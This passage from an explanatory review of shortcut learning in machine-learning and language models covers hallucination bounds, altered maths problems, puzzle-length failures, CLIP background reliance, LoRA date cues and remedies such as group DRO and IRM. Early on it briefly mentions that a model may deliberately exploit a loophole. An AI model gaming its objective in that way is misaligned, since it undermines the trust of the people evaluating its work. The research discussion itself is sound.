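|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Errors follow the cue, sometimes to below chance | Errors fall | No fixed prediction | Little change while the cue remains |
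| Leaked or memorised items | Leaked items stay right, new ones fail | Little change | Often more memorising | Worse, especially if the answer changes |
| Too little relevant data | Errors favour no particular cue | Little change, unless this adds relevant examples | Some gain | Little change |
| Limited capacity or computation | Errors depend on the size of the problem | Little change | Errors fall | Better if the new form splits the problem into steps |
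| Poor input encoding | Errors depend on the encoding | Little change | Some gain | Better if the new form exposes what was hidden |
| Unsuitable prompt | Errors favour no particular cue | Little change | Varies | Large gain without retraining |
| Missing information | Guesses are scattered, or follow a cue if there is one | Guesses become scattered, but not right | Little gain | No gain unless the prompt supplies the fact |
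| Faulty test | "Errors" fit another sensible reading, or no answer is right | Little change | Better models may still "fail" | Errors vanish when someone corrects the item |

Errors that follow a named cue are the best sign of a shortcut, because most other causes don't favour one particular wrong answer. But a model may also make such errors because it lacks information and guesses from the cue, or because it deliberately exploits a loophole.

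These explanations can also overlap. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Language models receive the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D. The extra computation made up for the poor encoding, so neither the encoding nor a lack of computation fully explains the error on its own.

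### Invented facts

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They explain such errors by comparing writing true statements with recognising them. In their recognition test, half the statements are true and come from the same distribution as the training data. The other half are random picks from a set *E* of plausible false statements. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "accepted" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. The main inequality is

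$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the recognition test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). There are |*V*| true statements and |*E*| false ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the statements the model accepts.

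The inequality follows from the two kinds of mistake in the recognition test:

1. Suppose the model accepts *k* false statements. Each has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so together the model generates them at least *k*/|*E*| of the time.
2. Suppose it rejects true statements that make up a share *q* of the training distribution. It must then give a total probability of at least *q* − δ to everything it rejects. True statements can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this, because each rejected statement has a probability of 1/|*E*| or less. The rest must go to false statements.
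3. Adding these amounts gives err ≥ *k*/|*E*| + *q* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ. Each half of the test contributes half of the error rate, so *k*/|*E*| + *q* is twice $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

A version of the bound for prompts uses the numbers of valid and wrong answers to each question. A question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio of valid to wrong answers is about 0.005. If a model gets 10% of the recognition test wrong and δ is 0.01, it must give false answers at least 18% of the time.

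Pretraining tends to make δ small, because whenever δ isn't zero, the model can lower its cross-entropy loss by scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down. A model that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it usually has a large δ because it fits the training text badly. The theorem therefore applies to base models that fit their text well, even when that text contains no falsehoods, but it doesn't make hallucination inevitable for every model.

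Birthdays are especially hard because nothing else about a person predicts them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already linked such errors to facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The version by Kalai and colleagues also subtracts an allowance for chance of 12 percentage points with a million training examples and 1.5 points with 100 million, so the bound is informative only for large datasets.

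Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores better on average. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, and a model that is 60% sure would expect to lose 3 points by answering. The argument about incentives is sound, but they didn't train models under both kinds of grading to measure how much hallucination the usual kind explains. If developers train models to do well under the usual grading, the resulting hallucinations come from a misspecified objective, not a shortcut.

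Other invented facts do follow a cue. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created 20,000 fictional people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer. They linked surnames to particular attributes. A person had the attribute linked to their surname with probability ρ, and a random one otherwise. They trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on 10,000 of these people, each described in 50 different texts. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about 5,000 of them and to say "I don't know" about people who weren't in the training data.

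The researchers tested the models on the other 5,000 people from pretraining and on 5,000 strangers. As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about strangers and correctly answered fewer questions about known people. Larger models did no better. The researchers tried to detect hallucinations from a model's uncertainty and probes of its activations. Some of these methods worked well when surnames carried no information, but most worked poorly at a ρ of 0.9. SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, showed the same pattern after further training on similar data.

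This confidence is reasonable, because at a ρ of 0.9 the surname gives the right answer for at least 90% of strangers drawn in the same way. Wang and colleagues similarly studied a simplified mathematical model in which a cue predicts the label 99% of the time in some regions. They proved that a predictor that generalises well becomes almost as confident about new examples in those regions as the correlation justifies. A detector based on confidence therefore can't tell a remembered fact from a good guess, which becomes a shortcut error when the surname misleads.

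The facts about strangers were missing from the training data, so both accounts apply to the strangers. The worse recall of known people is better evidence that the correlation itself does harm, because the models had seen each known person's facts in 50 texts. Counting the wrong answers that matched the surname would separate reliance on the cue from unnecessary refusals.

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and three other models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When the names appeared together more often, the models were more confident and more consistent, and their hallucinations were harder to detect. This is weaker evidence than the results from the planted correlation, because names that often appear together may differ from other names in many ways, and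 the association often supports the right answer.

| Change | Missing fact with no cue | Guess from a surname |
|---|---|---|
| Ask ten times | Answers tend to vary | Answers tend to agree |
| Change only the surname | No systematic change | The answer follows the new surname |
| Penalise wrong answers | More refusals | Little change, because confidence is high |

Kalai and colleagues' explanation fits the three different birthdays, and Wang and colleagues' explanation fits confident errors that repeat. Repetition alone doesn't prove that a model used a cue, because a model may repeat the same guess without one. Changing the surname to see whether the answer changes is a better test.

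### Altered maths problems

GSM8K is a widely used set of school maths problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and filled each one 50 times with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with a clause that doesn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models, and the table shows the percentage accuracy of four of them.

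| Model | Original | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that language models imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning formally, but the columns test different things. New names and numbers mainly test whether the original problems leaked into the training data, because a shortcut that worked on the original problem would usually work on another with the same structure. Extra clauses make the problem longer, so limited capacity could explain the errors. Only the irrelevant clause makes a cue that the model probably uses lead to a wrong answer.

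A memorised answer would still be correct if a problem's names changed, but not if its numbers did. Accuracy did stay closer to the original when only the names changed. But harder arithmetic would produce the same pattern, and the new numbers were often larger. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, gives the example of a template about toys. The original problem had 62 toys, but the template allowed only numbers from 100 to 500. The article estimates that Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. The difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points.

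That estimate covers one template, and arithmetic errors seem to explain less of the drop in Gemma 2 9B's score. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in the model's written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered problems. If each solution has four calculations, this difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but the score fell by 7.9.

The critics also question whether the variation between sets of altered problems needs special explanation. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score has a standard deviation of 4, so scores from 72 to 88 are unremarkable. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a true reasoner would solve either every version of a simple problem or none. They concede that their results aren't statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

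*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran 20 of the open models and allowed for differences in difficulty between templates. Eight models showed a significant change in accuracy. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests, so there probably is an effect, but in fewer models than the original paper suggested. In four of the eight, the change was no longer significant after allowing for larger numbers.

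Długosz and colleagues then changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote Python code and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests that calculation was the problem. Gemma 2B improved relative to the original problems when the format made it list the known quantities first, so it may have had trouble keeping track of them. Llama 3 8B often gave empty answers in unfamiliar formats. Only the results for Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B fitted the explanation that models reproduce learned patterns, and Długosz and colleagues couldn't rule out plain sensitivity to format. A non-significant result also doesn't prove that the drop is zero.

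Another way to look for leaked items is to test models on new exams. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on two years of AIME, an American maths competition. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, but models scored lower. This suggests that the older exam had leaked into the models' training data, although the two exams may also differ in ways that affect models but not people.

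The irrelevant clauses caused much larger drops in accuracy. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. A shortcut would explain this, because nearly every number in a school maths problem is needed for the answer. The prompt is a less likely cause. Showing Llama 3 8B eight worked solutions to versions of the same problem without the extra clause didn't restore its accuracy, although this did help some weaker models.

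A faulty test could also explain the failures. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a rerun of the irrelevant-clause test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original problems weren't public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. The models' accuracy dropped much as it had in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 problems passed. In one that failed, the added clause had a referee later change three of a player's baskets from three points to two. On the 117 problems that passed, accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero.

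Ambiguity therefore explains much of the drop in the rerun. But the filter may also have removed the clauses most likely to mislead a model, along with the ambiguous ones. A language model did the filtering, and it might label a clause ambiguous because it also tends to use every number. Another model kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the two often disagreed, but the drop was close to zero with either selection. Human judges could settle which clauses were ambiguous. Ambiguity is also a poor explanation for some of the original errors. In one problem, o1-preview applied last year's discount although the question asked what a customer should pay now.

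*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) also found that stronger models cope better when the same 100 problems are altered in several ways. Distracting context caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, and the stronger models largely coped with changes in format and wording. The original results therefore don't describe the best models of 2026, but the newer results don't explain why the older models failed.

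Changing only the extra clause in a problem could show whether a model is distracted or using a shortcut. The clause in the kiwi problem could be that five kiwis were small, that five were large, or that Oliver threw five away. A model that subtracts whenever a problem contains an extra number will answer 185 each time, which is right only in the last case. A distracted model should make more varied mistakes, and a model that understands the problem will subtract five only when Oliver threw them away. Running the same test on newly written problems would remove the effect of leaked items.

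### Long puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues turned from maths exams to puzzles whose size they could control. They tested models that write out long reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with *n* disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight disks. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although most were well below their length limits.

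Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the failures to the test. Some models had stopped early, and their output gave the length of the answer as the reason. When Lawsen instead asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks, their accuracy was very high, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that the models had learned the method. However, such programs are common, so writing one doesn't show that a model can carry out the moves itself.

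The output limit can't explain the collapse at eight disks. The next table uses Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, and its last two columns assume a constant chance of getting each move right.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the moves | Perfect solutions at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
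| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Under 1% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Under 1% | 2% |

Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens, more than enough for eight disks. The table also shows that a small, constant error rate can make accuracy collapse without any change in how a model solves the puzzle. The real error rate wasn't constant, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks.

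In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of a single answer can't be the only cause. Shojaee and colleagues had also found that supplying the solution method in the prompt didn't help, so the models they tested seem to have had trouble carrying it out.

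In *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model made the first 22 moves of a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle correctly, then lost track of the disks. It tried to put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3, and declared success after 63 of the 127 necessary moves. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy and makes it write down the position after every move, so that researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in updating the position. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) traces failures in other planning tasks to short-sighted early choices. Comparing where different sequences of moves would lead helped substantially, which suggests that too little computation at each choice was part of the problem.

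The dispute over another puzzle, River Crossing, has a clearer outcome. Actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. Shojaee and colleagues had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three. These are impossible, as Lawsen pointed out, so the models' failures on them were entirely due to the test. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs, and noted that the models had mostly failed with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

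The size of the River Crossing puzzle doesn't explain that failure well. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 2²ⁿ⁺¹ possible arrangements for *n* pairs before applying the safety rule, which is only 128 for three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training. They could check this by training a model on some River Crossing puzzles and testing it on others.

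When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle has a simple solution, in which one pair ferries the others across one at a time, in 197 crossings. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. It could therefore repeat a simple pattern many times but had more trouble when it had to search for a solution.

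None of these experiments shows that the models used a shortcut, because none identifies a cue that the models followed. One possible cue is the standard starting position of the Tower of Hanoi. A model that recites a familiar list of moves should fail when the disks start in an unusual position, even if the solution is just as long. If it does equally well from both positions, it isn't relying on the familiar start. All the models in the original dispute date from 2025 or earlier, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed don't apply to current models.

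### When several causes act together

A wrong answer can have more than one cause. A model that guesses a stranger's birth city from their surname does so both because it doesn't know the city and because surnames predicted cities in its training data. Supplying the city would correct the answer, while removing the correlation would turn a confident error into an uncertain guess or a refusal. Measuring the effect of each change is more useful than asking which cause is the real one.

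Researchers can test competing explanations for a failure by changing two things separately and then together. In an invented example, a model solves 60% of a set of maths problems that have larger numbers and an irrelevant clause. It solves 70% with smaller numbers, 80% without the clause and 95% with both changes. The separate gains are 10 and 20 points, but the combined gain is 35 because the model solves some problems only after both changes. It would therefore be misleading to divide the whole 35-point difference between arithmetic and distraction.

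The shortcut account explains nothing if every failure counts in its favour. After any wrong answer, someone can suggest that the model followed a cue that nobody has found. To test the account, researchers have to name the cue and predict which wrong answers it will produce before they run the experiment.

To test whether a model subtracts a number whenever a clause describes some items as "smaller", researchers could write hundreds of matched problems in which the clause describes the same number of items as smaller, larger or green. If the model makes the same number of mistakes with each word, and is no more likely to subtract after "smaller", it does not use this shortcut. It may still subtract any extra number, which is a different shortcut that needs a separate test using clauses without numbers.

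## Do larger models, more data or different training remove shortcuts?

Attempts to remove a shortcut can also show what caused it if they change only one factor at a time. Comparisons between released models rarely isolate one factor, because a newer model usually differs from an older one in size, training data and training method.

### Larger models

*Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) tested foundation models, CLIP for images and Llama 2 for text, zero-shot, meaning with a prompt describing each task but no training examples. The table compares their results, in per cent, with those of classifiers trained in the ordinary way on data containing the spurious correlation.

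| Task | Zero-shot, average | Zero-shot, worst group | Trained, average | Trained, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.0 | 59.4 | 98.8 | 70.7 |
| Celebrity photographs | 81.1 | 77.7 | 95.0 | 54.8 |
| Toxic comments | 85.8 | 59.3 | 92.4 | 61.4 |
| MNLI | 84.8 | 76.5 | 87.7 | 67.3 |

Zero-shot models had higher worst-group accuracy than the trained classifiers on two of the four tasks, although Setlur and colleagues conclude that the foundation models did no better than ordinary training. For the text tasks, the trained classifiers also used a different, older network, RoBERTa.

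Their evidence on size is cleaner because they ran the two text tasks on Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all pretrained on the same text. As the models grew, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy stayed the same or widened. Both accuracies may still have risen, but size didn't help more where the cue was misleading than it did on average.

Larger CLIP models did contain better features. When the researchers trained a new last layer to do well on every group, worst-group accuracy rose with the size of the network. As with last-layer retraining, the information was there, but the models didn't fully use it in their zero-shot answers. Asking the model to ignore the cue didn't reliably fix this. It raised worst-group accuracy by 9 percentage points on the celebrity photographs, lowered it by 6 on toxic comments and changed it little on the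 other two tasks.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, found a clearer benefit from size. They collected about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal and sorted them by background. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. The next table shows error rates for three CLIP models of increasing size, all trained on the same two billion captioned images.

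| CLIP model | Errors, easy backgrounds | Errors, hard backgrounds | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 26.8% | 46.8% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 17.8% | 33.7% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 12.4% | 23.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

The largest model lost about half as much accuracy as the smallest when the background became unusual. But it also made about half as many errors on the easy backgrounds, so the ratio between the two error rates didn't fall. Size may have made the models better at recognising animals in general without specifically changing how they use backgrounds. Wang and colleagues still found a benefit from size when they compared each model's accuracy on hard photographs with what its accuracy on easy ones would predict. *From What to How* (2025) likewise found that larger CLIP models were better at telling a class from both its known spurious look-alikes and unrelated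 classes.

The type of network can matter as much as its size. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to every test image, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. A vision transformer trained on the same images started with almost the same accuracy and lost only 8.7 points. The shortcut did not cause the ResNet-50's whole drop, because its predictions of "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points. The watermark probably also hid useful parts of the pictures. Even the largest models with the most training data did somewhat worse with the watermark.

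These models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, for which the evidence is less controlled. Newer GPT models did better than older ones on Chang's causal scenarios, but GPT-5 answered medical questions without the image more often than GPT-4o did. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size.

### One date in the fine-tuning data

A large pretrained model can still pick up a new shortcut when somebody fine-tunes it. Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, studied this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular and cheap method. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains only a correction to it:

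$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank of the adapter, which is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter has 8,192 at rank 1 and 524,288 at rank 64.

The researchers inserted a date at a random place in every training text of one class, then added the date to all 25,000 test texts. A model trained with the date only in class 0 put 24,686 of the test texts in class 0, and one trained with it only in class 1 put 24,488 in class 1. A model trained without the dates split the texts 14,003 to 10,997. One irrelevant item per text was therefore enough to control nearly every prediction. Because the date perfectly predicted the class in training, the models could reach a low loss without using anything else in the text.

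*When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026) extended this work to weaker cues, more models and images. When only half of the texts in a class contained a single inserted date, higher-rank adapters benefited more from it. When the inserted dates made up a tenth of each affected text, lower-rank adapters benefited more. The table shows how much accuracy several models gained, in percentage points, when the film reviews used for testing contained the helpful dates.

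| Model | Parameters | Gain at rank 1 | Gain at rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Arctic xs | 22 million | 20.1 | 7.0 |
| OpenELM | 270 million | 18.5 | 1.7 |
| OpenELM | 3 billion | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Mateos Salles suggests that even a rank-1 adapter can represent the effect of a date, but that representing what a review means takes a higher rank. If so, a higher rank helps once dates alone no longer explain the training data.

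This is hard to confirm from accuracy gains. A model that classifies 95% of ordinary reviews correctly can gain at most 5 percentage points from the dates, while one that classifies 75% correctly can gain 25. Larger models and larger adapters usually classify better, so they would show smaller gains even if they relied on the dates just as much. Putting the dates into reviews of the opposite class would be a fairer test. Size alone doesn't protect a model from shortcuts, since a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model still gained 12.3 points in a somewhat different set-up.

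### Changing the data

Adding more data of the same kind helps little if the new examples contain the same correlation. Wang and colleagues found that ViT-B/16 models trained on 400 million and 2 billion images from LAION lost nearly the same accuracy on unusual backgrounds, 20.9 and 20.0 points. The same model trained on one billion images from DataComp, a more carefully filtered collection, lost 16.1 points. The larger ViT-L/14 lost 16.0 points when trained on the 2 billion LAION images and 9.4 when trained on DataComp. But the ratio of the error rates stayed at about 1.9, so filtering, like size, may have improved recognition in general. In an earlier test, *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that a CLIP model trained on 400 million images was more sensitive to backgrounds than a model of a different design trained on 12 million.

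Classifiers trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy on the animal test than CLIP models with similar networks. But Wang and colleagues had used a CLIP model to choose the animals and backgrounds, keeping the cases where it did badly, so the result doesn't show that ImageNet is the better training set. Older tests had the opposite bias, because researchers had designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers.

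Developers who know the cue can also balance the data, giving each combination of answer and cue equal weight. This requires knowing the cue's value in every training example, and it can mean discarding most of the data. In the example with cows and camels, the smallest groups have 50 photographs, so a balanced subset contains 200 of the original 1,000. With two independent cues that are each right 95% of the time, only 0.25% of the examples in a class contradict both, so a subset with equal numbers of all the combinations would contain 1% of the data.

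Adding diversity requires less labelling, but somebody has to choose what to vary. In the robot experiments, filming a third object with both cameras removed the shortcut, while giving every task its own viewpoint made it worse. The new examples have to break the link between cue and answer, which more varied cues don't do by themselves.

The third option is to intervene on the cue. If hospital staff assigned markers to scans at random, the markers would carry no information about disease, whatever had caused the original correlation. Developers can often do this with software. Li and colleagues added the watermark to random ImageNet photographs and retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50, which cut the accuracy loss on watermarked images from 25.4 to 5.8 points. They needed to know what the cue looked like, but they didn't need to label which photographs already had it. Most of the accuracy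 loss disappeared when they changed only which training images had the watermark, so the training data contributed to the failure.

### Training for the worst group

Instead of the average loss, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss in whichever group $G$ currently has the highest:

$$\min_f \; \max_G \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y) \mid x \in G\big]$$

Here *f* is the model and ℓ is its loss on one example. For the cows and camels, the background rule has an average loss of 0.33, lower than the 0.69 from giving each animal a 50% probability. Under group DRO, the 50% prediction is better, because the background rule has a loss of 2.30 on the two rare groups. A shape-based rule with a loss of 0.20 in every group would be better than both under either objective.

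In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 93.2% on Waterbirds, 90.8% on the celebrity photographs, 80.2% on toxic comments and 81.5% on MNLI. This is good evidence that averaging the loss over unbalanced groups contributes to the failures. However, when Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced the method for neural networks in 2019, they reported that it doesn't help if a large network memorises the training examples, because the training loss is then close to zero in every group and there is no worst group left to improve. They had to penalise the network's weights more strongly or stop training early before group DRO helped.

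Group DRO also requires a group label for each training example. Setlur and colleagues reduced this labelling work by using foundation models, which were poor at ignoring the cue but recognised it with at least 87% accuracy even in the worst group. They described the cue in a prompt, had a model label it in every training example and then ran group DRO with those labels. On all four tasks, worst-group accuracy was within 3 points of what group DRO achieved with human labels.

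The objective used to train CLIP, which matches images with their captions, has also been proposed as a protection against shortcuts. Mateos Salles put a coloured patch on every training image of one class. Fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder as an ordinary classifier produced a gap of about 10 points between images with and without the patch, but fine-tuning the whole model to match captions produced hardly any gap with similar patches. However, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on objects that usually appeared against a particular colour, and found that the caption-matching objective was no more robust than ordinary training when the colours changed. The two studies used different images, cues and strengths of correlation, so the obvious next step is to run both objectives on both datasets.

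### Looking for rules that hold everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) doesn't need a label for the cue. It needs data from several environments, such as different hospitals, in which the cue's link to the answer varies. Arjovsky and colleagues, who proposed it in 2019, split the model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a final classifier *w*. They looked for features for which a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment *e*:

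$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

$R_e$ is the average loss in environment *e*. This problem is very hard to solve directly, so in practice they fixed the classifier at *w* = 1 and added a penalty:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

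The penalty measures how quickly the loss in each environment would change if the model became slightly more or less confident. This rate is zero in any environment where the model is already the best possible.

The main test of IRM used coloured digits. A digit's shape indicated the right answer 75% of the time in both training environments, while its colour did so 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. A rule that predicts from colour with 85% confidence has an average loss of 0.42, compared with 0.56 for the best shape rule. But the slope of its loss as confidence increases is −0.09 in the first environment, where it should be more confident, and +0.09 in the second, where it should be less confident. These slopes cancel out in ordinary training, but IRM squares them before adding them, which gives a penalty of 0.015. The shape rule has a penalty of zero, so it has the lower total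 under IRM once the penalty's weight, λ, exceeds about 19. On test images where colour was right only 10% of the time, ordinary training reached about 17% accuracy and IRM about 67%.

In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of IRM, compared IRM, group DRO and other methods with ordinary training on seven datasets, tuning all of them with equal care. None beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average. A major difficulty is choosing settings such as λ, because a model that uses the cue will score better on data from familiar environments. The result is compatible with group DRO's success on Waterbirds, because the groups there are defined by the cue itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used whole environments, such as photographs and sketches, which may differ in many ways.

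Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski showed that IRM can fail even with unlimited data. In a linear model, IRM needs more environments than there are independent spurious features. Suppose X-rays from two hospitals contain ten cues whose links to disease differ between the hospitals. A weighted combination of these cues can have the same link to disease in both hospitals and so satisfy IRM's constraint. This combination may have a lower loss than the stable features, but it stops working at a third hospital. They also proved that a non-linear model can very nearly satisfy IRM on the training environments and still behave like an ordinarily trained model on data that differ enough from them.

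### Removing one shortcut can expose another

Most of these experiments involve a single cue, but Li and colleagues built a dataset of car pictures with two cues, the background and an object beside the car. The task was to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of the cars had a background that matched their type, and 95% had a matching object, such as a fire hydrant for urban cars or a cow for country cars. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when one or both cues were misleading.

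| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO with both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Reducing the harm from one cue more than doubled the harm from the other. Li and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on the remaining cue, but the harm could also grow without any change in reliance. Suppose a network adds up three numbers and answers correctly if the total is positive. The car contributes +2, and each cue contributes +3 if it is right and −3 if it is wrong. If only the object is misleading, the background cancels it out and the total is 2 + 3 − 3 = 2. If training removes the background's contribution, the total becomes 2 − 3 = −1, even though the object's weight hasn't changed. Testing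 the cars against a neutral background before and after the remedy would distinguish the two explanations, though the new errors are equally harmful under both.

The same pattern is much weaker in their ImageNet results. Training with altered textures, for example, increased the watermark's effect on the carton class from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 test photographs per class, so this is a difference of three photographs.

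Li and colleagues also trained several last layers, each on images with a different cue altered, and another classifier that sets the weight given to each layer. On the car pictures, this reduced the loss in accuracy to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both. The developers had to know both kinds of cue in advance.

### Averaging over edits at test time

People who use a language model often can't retrain it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, developed a remedy that changes only the inputs. For each text *x*, an editor produces one version $x_s$ for every possible value *s* of the cue. The model *M* gives a probability for each version, and the method averages them:

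$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s(x)\, M(x_s)$$

The result no longer depends on the cue's original value, provided that the weights don't depend on it either.

Suppose a model has to decide whether a biography describes a paralegal or an attorney. In its training data, 95% of paralegals were women and 95% of attorneys were men. Based on the job description alone, one biography is 70% likely to describe a paralegal. If the model has learned its training data perfectly, it will give a probability of 98% when the biography is about a woman and 11% when the same biography is about a man. A plain average of the two probabilities is 54%, while weighting them by 0.68 and 0.32 gives the correct 70%.

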